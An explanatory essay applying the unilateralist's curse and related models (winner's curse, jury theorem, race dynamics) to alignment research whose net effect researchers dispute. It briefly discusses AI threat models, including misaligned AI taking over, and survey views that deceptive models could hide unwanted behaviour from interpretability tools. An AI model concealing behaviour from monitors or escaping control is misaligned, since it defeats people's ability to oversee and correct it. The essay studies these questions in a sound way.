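# The unilateralist's curse among alignment researchers who disagree whether a project helps or harms

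## What it means for an alignment project to help or harm

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful project to become more likely to go ahead as more people are able to start it on their own judgment. It can arise when they all mean well but disagree about whether anyone should start it. This may happen in AI safety research. Suppose five research groups have each found the same method for making AI models follow instructions far more reliably, and any of them could publish it. Four of the groups think publishing would do more harm than good, because companies would use the method to sell powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe. The fifth group thinks the method would prevent accidents, and publishes it. Everyone then has the method, even though four of the five groups held back.

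Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend or act on values that people would endorse. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several aims that researchers pursue under this name. Some researchers consider a system aligned when it reliably carries out its users' tasks. Others judge it by its effects on society, such as whether it spreads misinformation or repeats the biases in its training data. The earliest use of the term concerns future systems more capable than people, which might pursue their own goals and take control from humans.

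A researcher's choice among these aims depends largely on their threat model, an account of how advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. Jha and colleagues distinguish between harms caused by incompetent systems and harms caused by competent systems with the wrong goals, and they show that the two can call for opposite measures. Their example is work on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A researcher who worries about misinformation will want fewer of them. A researcher who worries about takeover may object to the same work unless specific countermeasures come with it, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more capable, and a more capable system is more dangerous if it has the wrong goals.

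The sign of a project is whether its total effect on the world is good (positive) or bad (negative). A project can achieve what its designers hoped and still have a negative sign if its harmful side effects outweigh the benefit. A disputed-sign project is one that some informed researchers think is helpful and others think is harmful.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much of alignment research belongs in this class. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) refers to systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task. Nielsen considers such systems dangerous because of the power they confer, regardless of who controls them. They would help people discover cheap technologies capable of killing most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. Alignment work brings superintelligence closer by making AI products more attractive, but it doesn't remove this danger, because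 others can build a system without the safeguards or retrain an existing one to remove them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, including loss of control. He could therefore agree with an alignment researcher about every technical result of a project and still think the project harmful when the researcher thinks it helpful. Much of their disagreement is about how fast institutions can adapt. Nielsen doubts that laws and defences can adapt as fast as AI uncovers new dangers. If they can, it matters less that alignment work leaves fewer years to prepare, and its benefits remain.

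### How safety work could do harm

Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (June 2026) covers eight risks that Schmied takes seriously. Some concern AI systems, which might become hostile to people who try to control them, or might have interests that count morally. Others are that activism could turn the public against the cause, or that integrity could decline as the field grows and professionalizes. Three of the eight bear directly on the choice of research projects.

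Safety research can speed up AI progress in general, a side effect called a capabilities externality. The speed-up can come from a technique itself, or from the people the field trains and the money and attention it attracts. Schmied notes that critics raised this point about learning from human feedback (training chatbots on people's judgments) and now raise it about interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model). He adds that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who thinks society needs time to prepare will see the speed-up as a harm, while one who expects AI to be mostly beneficial may see it as a benefit.

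Safety research can also reassure people more than it protects them. Suppose a company will release a model only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The true chance is 20% and the company believes it is 10%, so it doesn't release the model. A research team then improves the model, which lowers the true chance to 15% and the company's estimate to 4%. The company releases it. The model is safer, but the risk it poses to the world has risen from zero to 15%. If the company had been going to release the model anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 20% to 15%. Whether the research helps or harms therefore depends on what the company would otherwise have done, which the research team may have no way of knowing.

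A project can also cause a harm that Schmied doesn't list, by damaging a safety tool that other people rely on. An interpretability tool can expose deception only while a model's internal activity reveals it. If developers train a model until the tool no longer raises an alarm, they may have removed the deception or only hidden it from the tool. Researchers disagree about how fragile such tools are. In the summer of 2026, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) surveyed 14 researchers, as well as readers of an online forum, and reported the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. Among the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The researchers were more evenly split, with a mean of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One of them expected it "only if we apply strong training pressure".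 On that view, a single project that applies such pressure could ruin the tool for everyone else.

Political side effects vary the most. Schmied points out that many safety measures make takeover by AI less likely relative to takeover by a group of people, which might be worse. Methods that keep a model obedient help whoever gives it orders. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) documents cases in which this has already happened. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same technique to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and their cases involve well-established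 methods. It is harder to measure how much one further paper would add to what a censor can already do.

### The odds that a project helps

Schmied opens his list with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. It comes from a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone with a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident that it would do good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He thought that the figure moves towards just over 50% as a person takes more considerations into account.

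Karnofsky's reason is that the considerations conflict. He worries about AI systems taking over the world and about the wrong people doing so, and a measure against one often makes the other more likely. Even a sound piece of alignment research might draw people away from an approach that would have worked better. It will also influence policy by making the problem look easier or harder than legislators had supposed, and policy can do harm by either concentrating power or dispersing it. Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in. He was judging projects by their effect on the whole long-run future, and he conceded that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope narrows.

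Wiblin was more optimistic, putting the odds at about 60 to 40 that work on alignment, interpretability and security would turn out, in 20 or 50 years, to have helped rather than hurt. He thought it even more likely that any given project would not matter at all. Schmied gives a similar estimate of about 60% that safety work has done more good than harm so far, though he says he holds the number loosely.

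Wiblin also asked whether doubling all safety work at once could have only a 51% chance of improving matters. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would be higher, because random errors cancel out over many projects. Suppose that each project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, independently of the others. With 101 projects, the chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is about 58%. With 10,001 projects, it is about 98%. This result depends heavily on the projects being independent. If most projects rest on the same threat model and that model is wrong, they go wrong together. Even if errors do cancel out across the field, a person choosing one project still faces the odds for that project.

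Another defence of safety work is that it can be worth doing despite its side effects. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, compared AI developers to people driving in fog across ground with heaps of gold, hidden spikes and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster, but Cotra would still clear it if they were already heading for the cliff. She would reject work that only makes AI systems more powerful, but would accept some acceleration in return for a large gain in understanding or control. Her argument is strongest when developers will press on regardless, and weaker for the company above, which would have kept its model in the laboratory.

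Specialists are optimistic about their own subjects. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of safety and security research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. All but one of them named at least one area as both important and likely to repay an investment of $10 million. This gives only limited support to the view that such research helps, because the survey recruited mainly researchers who had written key publications in those areas. It also asked how much harm a solution would prevent once in use, but not what harm the research might do on the way. One respondent raised that concern unprompted about the top-ranked area, forecasting the abilities that models gain as they grow, and said the safety benefits might be offset by advances in capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses.

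### How far researchers disagree

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, draws on 17 interviews from March 2023 to February 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest, but the interviewer asked people whether their favoured research could backfire, which few later surveys have done. Six of the 17 named interpretability as a promising direction, and two spoke against it. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Adam Gleave, one of the interviewees, said the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

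*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives more recent figures, from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Most respondents (73%) wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. They were divided on takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this problem, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. Critics objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle, which one critic estimated accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject, so a wider sample would probably have disagreed more.

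The respondents gave their views on dangers and priorities and were not asked whether a particular project helps or harms, so the survey is only indirect evidence that projects whose effect is disputed are common. It does show that people who lead the field hold very different threat models, and whether a project helps or harms depends in large part on the threat model.

Researchers with good intentions can still disagree about whether a project helps or harms, because most of the disagreement is about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the points on which the two sides diverge in the wider debate over existential risk from AI. Across 7,477 paired comparisons, 37% of the divergences concerned causes and effects, 25% concerned forecasts, and 16% concerned values. Some researchers do disagree about values. In CaML's poll, the researchers leaned towards the view that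 preventing extreme future suffering now deserves priority over preventing extinction, while the forum voters leaned the other way, though CaML had chosen a panel with an unusual number of specialists in suffering and animal welfare. The five groups in the invented case could have the same values, since each wants to prevent a catastrophe, but they expect different things to happen after publication.

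Sincere researchers may even find their errors harder to notice. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He does not accuse them of bad faith. He argues that alignment work is enjoyable, well paid and a good match for their skills, and that companies hire people whose beliefs already suit the market, so a researcher can honestly arrive at a favourable estimate and seldom be prompted to doubt it. Karnofsky says that people, himself included, tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are.

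## The unilateralist's curse and its arithmetic

When researchers disagree about whether a project helps or harms, some of them are wrong, and how much their mistakes matter depends on who can start it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and modeled it mathematically. It defines a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can start a project, or block it, whatever the others think.

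"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an invented example in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The average global temperature drops by almost one degree, which affects all twenty countries.

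Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and adds that most cities could afford such a programme too, which would make it almost certain that somebody starts one. He doubts that a city would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations, in which they share what they know. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection. He names future AI as an example, because it is new and under-regulated and carries a small chance of an extreme disaster.

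The paper's best-known historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), a genetic study led by Joel Alves, traces the invasion to Austin's animals but notes that numerous earlier introductions had failed to spread. Austin's rabbits probably did better because of their wild ancestry. According to the Texas broadcaster KVIA, five rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and at least 90 more importations followed over the next 70 years. Many settlers therefore tried to introduce rabbits, rather than holding back because they believed it would be harmful,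 and one attempt succeeded. The geoengineering case illustrates the curse better because its outcome depends on a single country's judgement.

### The model

In the model, N agents each decide whether to start the same project. The project's true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the project is harmful and is the same whoever starts it. No agent knows V*, but each has an estimate of it, which equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error would not help predict another's. The probability that an error is no greater than x is F(x). A naive agent starts the project whenever their own estimate is above zero.

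Suppose the project is harmful. An agent will start it only if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which takes an error greater than −V*. (If V* is −1, the error has to be greater than 1.) Each agent therefore holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one agent starts the project, so the probability of that is

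P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the unit of value is the size of a typical error. For a project with V* = −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent holds back 84% of the time and mistakenly acts 16% of the time. With two agents, the chance that both hold back is 0.841 × 0.841, or about 0.71, so the chance that at least one acts is 29%. The table continues the calculation and adds results for a good project with V* = +1. The last column gives the average value gained per project if half of all projects are worth +1 and half −1.

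| Agents able to act | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project is missed | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 82% | less than 0.01% | 0.09 |

As the group grows, the chance that someone starts the harmful project rises towards 100%. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves this and gives the one exception. If there is an upper limit to how wrong anyone can be, and the project's harm exceeds that limit, nobody will make a large enough mistake to start it.

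The chance that someone starts a harmful project also depends on how harmful it is. Five agents start a project worth −0.5 about 84% of the time, but one worth −2 only 11% of the time and one worth −3 less than 1% of the time. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is greatest for projects worth about −1. Milder projects go ahead more often but do less damage, and agents rarely mistake a terrible project for a good one.

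That last point is reassuring only if errors are small compared with the harm. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the project worth −2 goes ahead 58% of the time. Armstrong expects estimates to vary widely when a project carries a small chance of an extreme disaster, because there is little data and each person's conclusion depends on their theory of how the disaster would happen. Threat models in AI safety are theories of this kind.

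### Why the bias runs one way

An agent has a 16% chance of rejecting a good project worth +1 and the same chance of accepting a harmful one worth −1. In a group, one agent's mistake is enough to start the harmful project, but the good project is lost only if every agent mistakenly rejects it. With five agents, the good project is lost about once in 10,000 cases.

Adding agents therefore also does some good, since a person deciding alone would have missed 16% of the good projects. In the table, a second agent does not change the average value, because the gain from extra good projects exactly equals the loss from extra harmful ones. From the third agent onwards the loss is larger, because hardly any good projects are still being missed. These results assume that good and harmful projects are equally common and equally important. If good projects were much more common, a larger group could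 still do better than one person deciding alone.

The curse is also weaker when people can reverse a project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it does not disappear, because undoing a mistake takes resources and the damage may occur before anyone notices. People who disagree may even end up in a wasteful struggle, with some restarting the project each time others stop it.

In the veto version of the curse, any agent can block a project, so the most pessimistic agent decides for everyone and the group is biased toward inaction. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. Suppose five agents each have a veto over a good project worth +1, which goes ahead only if all five estimates are above zero. Each estimate has a 0.841 probability of being above zero, so the probability that all five are is 0.42, and the group blocks the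 good project 58% of the time. But it lets through a harmful project worth −1 only once in 10,000 cases.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) had described both patterns three decades earlier in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They compared two organisations, each with two reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. Either reviewer can approve a project in the first organisation, while both must approve it in the second. The first accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. With the error rates used above, the first would accept 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, and the second would accept 71% and 2.5%.

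Sah and Stiglitz choose between these rules by looking at the projects on which the two reviewers disagree. One approval should be enough if those projects do more good than harm on average, but it is better to require both if they do more harm. The right rule therefore depends on how common good projects are and on how much good projects help and bad ones harm. The model of the curse doesn't determine either.

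### Good intentions and unbiased estimates

The curse can arise even when no one is selfish. The agents in the model, like the five research groups, all mean well and would agree if they knew V*.

The curse can also occur when nobody is optimistic by temperament. Each agent is as likely to guess too low as too high, and the average estimate of a large group would be close to the truth, but the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate. A group of careful, impartial people can therefore start too many harmful projects even if none of them has a habit that needs correcting.

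Bostrom and colleagues treat individual bias as a separate problem, though it can make the curse worse. If the agents shared the optimism that Karnofsky suspects in people, and every estimate were too high by 0.5, a single agent's chance of starting the project worth −1 would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five would start it from 58% to 84%. A pessimistic bias of the same size would give only partial protection, since at least one of five agents would still start the project 29% of the time, and at least one of ten 50% of the time.

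### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse is modelled on a problem in auctions called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988, *The Winner's Curse*) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Suppose that several companies bid for the right to drill on land that would be worth the same to any of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate will tend to win, and it may well pay more than the land is worth. The engineers remarked that a winner should be much more worried after outbidding fifty companies than after outbidding two or three.

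Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, tested the effect on 419 business students. They held 48 auctions of items such as jars of coins, each worth $8, and told the students that they were competing in groups of between 4 and 26. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The curse did not always occur, since the average winning bid was below $8 in 22 of the auctions. The students did not bid more cautiously when they had more rivals, although the winner of a larger auction is more likely to have overestimated the prize.

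Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. Thaler describes a study of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico, on which companies lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies had made money, but that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding less. These studies provide stronger evidence that winners tend to bid too much than that they usually lose money.

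The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same statistical cause, but bidders want to profit, while the agents in a unilateralist situation want to do good. This also changes who is harmed by a mistake. A company that overpays for a lease loses its own money and has a strong reason to be more careful next time. When one country mistakenly decides to cool the planet, the whole world suffers the harm.

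Thaler notes that perfectly rational bidders would avoid the winner's curse by asking what the prize is likely to be worth if their bid is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues derive a similar rule for unilateralist situations, under which an agent acts only if their estimate exceeds a threshold that rises with the size of the group.

### The average and the highest estimate

The same five agents would do much better if they voted. The reason is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the exact conditions. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right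 (if the number of voters stays odd, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

In the example above, each agent judges the project correctly 84% of the time. With the same five people and the same estimates, a majority vote would approve the harmful project in only 3% of cases, compared with 58% when any of them can act alone. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, while unilateral action follows the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, which says that people should act alone less often, by enough to remove this bias.

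Both results depend on independent errors, and according to the encyclopedia entry, real voters rarely meet this condition. They often rely on the same evidence and methods, so they tend to be wrong together. This makes voting less reliable but the curse milder. Suppose half of the variance in each agent's error comes from a source that affects all five, such as a misleading experiment they have all read about. A majority would then approve the harmful project about 11% of the time, up from 3%. The chance that at least one agent would start it alone would fall from 58% to about 41%. If all five always made the same error, both figures would be 16%, as for a single person.

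### Races between rivals

Companies may also start harmful projects because they are competing, which is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a case in which two developers each decide whether to let an AI system design a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. A developer that starts this process gains 1, but the process causes expected damage of r to both developers. If both start it, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

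Suppose that r is 3/4. Each developer is better off by 1/4 if it goes ahead, whatever the other does. But if both go ahead, each loses 1/2, and both would have been better off if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing information would not help the developers, because neither has misjudged anything. They would need an agreement that each could trust the other to keep. In the unilateralist's curse, agents who shared all their information might well agree to hold back, because they already have the same goal.

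Conitzer shows that the size and nature of the risk can change the developers' incentives. If r is 1/4, both developers gain when both go ahead. If r is 3/2, the damage to each developer exceeds its own benefit, so even a selfish developer will hold back. A second process might also add no further danger, for example because either every such process would destroy everything or none would. In that case, a developer that expects its rival to go ahead might as well do the same, because it faces the full risk anyway and would at least get the benefit.

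*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who race to deploy a technology even though its expected value is negative. In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy it despite the harm to society. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, greater harm makes a mistaken launch less likely, as long as people's errors do not grow with it.

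A real case can involve both problems at once. If r is 3/2 and damage adds up, two well-informed developers will hold back, but one that wrongly believes r is below 1 will go ahead. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether that developer acted from greed or a mistaken estimate.

### Disagreement without a curse

People can also disagree about a project without the curse arising. If one committee makes the decision, the most optimistic member cannot act for everyone, although the committee may still be wrong. There is also no curse when each person's choice affects only themselves, since those who think the project is harmful can stay out of it. And if people disagree because they want different things, there may be no single value V* about which some of them are mistaken. In that case, the model doesn't determine who should give way.

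In one survey, AI safety leaders put the risk of catastrophe at anywhere from 5% to 95%. Such disagreement creates a unilateralist situation only for projects that would affect everyone and that any one of them could start or block alone, so the survey by itself is not evidence of the curse.

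## When the curse applies to a research project

The 58% figure for five groups assumes conditions that real research may not meet. Each group must be able to do the project alone, one group doing it must be enough to produce the result, and it must matter little which group that is. The groups must also want the same outcome and make at least partly independent errors, and the result must be hard to undo. The calculations below use the same example of five groups, a project worth −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

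### Who could act alone

If only one group can do a project, there is no curse. The group may still misjudge the project, but only 16% of the time, like any single agent. Research that requires access to a company's unreleased model may be such a project, because outsiders cannot do it.

One could object that most research is like this, since two teams seldom have the same idea at once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy cites a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, and infers a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. He also cites a study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017, which found that more than one team had independently worked out the structures of 2.9% of proteins. Simultaneous discovery is more common for ideas that people can recognize in advance as important.

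But these figures count teams that finished the same project, and the curse depends on teams that could have done it and chose not to. If four groups decide that a method is too dangerous to publish, there will be no record of their decision in the journals. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power and decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. A researcher who notices that nobody has published an obvious idea therefore can't easily tell whether nobody has thought of it or several people have decided not to publish it.

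### Whether one group is enough

Some projects need more than one group. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern, describes a version of the curse in which any two actors can start a project together. If a project needs two of the five groups, the chance that at least two approve the harmful one falls from 58% to 18%, and they miss a good project worth +1 only 0.3% of the time. This protection weakens as the field grows, and with ten groups the chance that at least two approve the harmful project is 49%.

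Much research also comes in small increments. Suppose the harm of −1 consists of five equal parts, and each of five groups decides whether to contribute one. Each contributes by mistake 16% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.16, the same as if one agent decided on the whole project. If any one group could cause all of the harm, the expected harm would be 0.58. When contributions add up, the total depends on how many groups are mistaken, and the most optimistic group has no special influence. Adding groups would increase the harm from a bad line of research and the benefit from a good one in the same proportion.

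A single project can be decisive even in a field that usually advances in increments. The first demonstration that a method works may persuade companies to copy it when they would never have paid to search for it themselves. A small improvement can also change a decision. The company in the earlier example releases its model once it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, so a paper that lowers its estimate from 5.1% to 4.9% has as large an effect as the release itself.

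In the model, the project has the same value whoever does it, but in practice some groups are more careful than others. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that this makes the curse worse, because error-prone actors are more likely to start a harmful project and to carry it out badly. But a group may rate its project highly because it would do the work better than others, for example by publishing a method together with tests of its weaknesses. Its estimate may then be correct for its own version of the project. If the group would welcome the same project from a rival, its optimism is about the project itself, and the curse can apply.

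### Disagreement about facts and about values

The agents in the model are all trying to estimate one true value, V*. Researchers with different moral values may not be estimating the same thing. Suppose a project makes human extinction less likely but mass suffering among animals or digital minds more likely. Two researchers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the project is good. If one goes ahead, neither has misjudged anything, and sharing evidence would not resolve their disagreement.

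Economists call a similar situation the free-driver problem. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) uses the example of geoengineering, which might cost only about $8 billion a year. A single country that felt threatened by heat could pay for it and impose the cooling on everyone. The country that wants the most cooling decides for the rest, even if every country predicts the effects correctly. Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority for any increase in cooling. The problem differs from the unilateralist's curse because a country that simply prefers a cooler climate has no reason to lower its estimate of the benefits when it learns that others disagree. To an outsider, the two look the same, since one country acts over the objections of others.

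The earlier figures from *Why They Disagree* suggest that most disagreement about existential risk from AI concerns causes and forecasts. Only 11% of the root disagreements, those that do not depend on another disagreement, are about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a failure. The analysis covered guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, so the proportions could differ among alignment researchers.

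A dispute that seems to be about values can be partly about what words mean. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, forum voters split into two camps. Some who agreed seem to have compared the community's attention with the scale of the suffering, while some who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give.

The curse can also apply to researchers whose values differ. Two people who weigh extinction and suffering differently will still agree to oppose a project that they expect to increase both. If they disagree about whether a project helps or harms, but would agree if they expected the same effects, at least one of them is making the kind of mistake the model describes.

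### When researchers share their errors

Experts often make similar judgements because they have similar information and training. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Other studies found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. These figures do not directly measure shared error, because experts who are right also agree with one another.

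Researchers who share a threat model are likely to misjudge a project in the same direction. Suppose three of the five groups expect misaligned AI to take over and the other two expect people to misuse AI. If the groups in each camp always make the same error, there are only two independent chances of a mistake, and the risk falls to 29%. The table compares this case with weaker and stronger forms of sharing.

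| How the five groups' errors are related | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| All independent | 58% |
| Two camps, with half of the variance shared within each camp | 49% |
| Half of the variance shared by all five groups | 41% |
| Two camps, with identical errors within each camp | 29% |
| Identical errors in all five groups | 16% |

The risk therefore depends on the number of separate sources of error. If groups in the same camp make identical errors, adding a sixth group to either camp leaves the risk at 29%. If the sixth group instead uses a third threat model and makes its own errors, the risk rises to 40%.

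Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of experts with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent experts. When someone combines the estimates of J experts, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five experts with a correlation of 0.5 are thus worth about 1.7 independent ones. The strength of the curse depends on the highest estimate, so this formula does not measure it. With the same correlation, five groups that can each act alone carry a risk of 41%, about the same as the 40% for three independent groups. Shared errors can therefore remove most of the benefit of consulting several people while leaving much of the curse in place.

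It is unclear how many independent camps alignment research has. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs: that AI is a tool people can control and switch off, and that it is an agent that may develop its own drives and escape control. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and they leaned strongly towards the second view. Their average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. On this question, alignment researchers may form a single camp, while many of the engineers who could use their methods belong to the other.

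Alignment researchers also know a good deal about one another's opinions. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that they were impressively accurate at predicting how promising their community found different lines of research. They are therefore less likely to form their judgements in isolation, although they can know what colleagues think without agreeing.

If all the groups make the same error, their number no longer matters, but no group will object. Five groups that rely on the same flawed theory may all favour a harmful project. A majority vote would approve it too, and the groups might take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Disagreement between two camps would at least give them a reason to check their reasoning.

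### Undoing a project

People cannot easily take back information once it is public. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced together the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good, but nobody could have made the mechanism secret again.

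Some alignment work is easier to undo, which makes the curse more frequent but much less harmful. A company that has trained a model with a bad method, for example, can withdraw the model and train another without that method. Suppose people can repair half of the damage, so that the project is worth −0.5 and the groups' estimates shift to match. The chance that at least one of the five groups starts it rises to 84%, but the expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.42. If people can repair nine tenths of the damage, the project goes ahead 95% of the time and the expected loss is only about 0.10.

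This assumes that someone will do the repair. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) analyse whether countries could deter a neighbour from cooling the planet by threatening to use a technology that cancels the effect. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to cancel a method that companies are already using. The companies would have to give it up themselves, even if it made their products more attractive.

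### If someone else would do it anyway

A researcher who thinks a project is harmful may still see no point in holding back if they expect someone else to do it anyway. This is a good excuse if another group is certain to do the same work in the same way at about the same time. But then the researcher's own work does no good either, so the argument gives no reason to do the project.

Someone might answer that it is better for a responsible group to do the work than a reckless one. An essay in TIME describes the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, one that takes greater risks might control the future. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that people who fear a dangerous machine can also try to stop anyone from building it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

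Replacement is also less certain than it may seem. Clancy calculates that if someone abandons an idea, and there is a 2–3% chance each year that another person publishes it, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54–67%. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation and made different discoveries. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. If many teams are pursuing an idea, one of them will publish it sooner. If the chance is 50% a year, only one such idea in eight will still be unpublished after three years.

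In that case, holding back mainly delays the result. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar situations mostly brings deployment forward and does little to make systems more reliable when they are deployed. He still considers the subject valuable training and doesn't call for researchers to avoid it. How much a delay matters depends on what people would do with the time. Someone who expects governments to use an extra year to prepare will value it far more than someone who expects them to waste it.

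The argument also assumes that one worker takes the place of another. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee adds to the total. Similarly, a new group in a research field may add to the amount of research done there. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability but later played it down. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it advises that people need much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that being replaceable gives them little impact.

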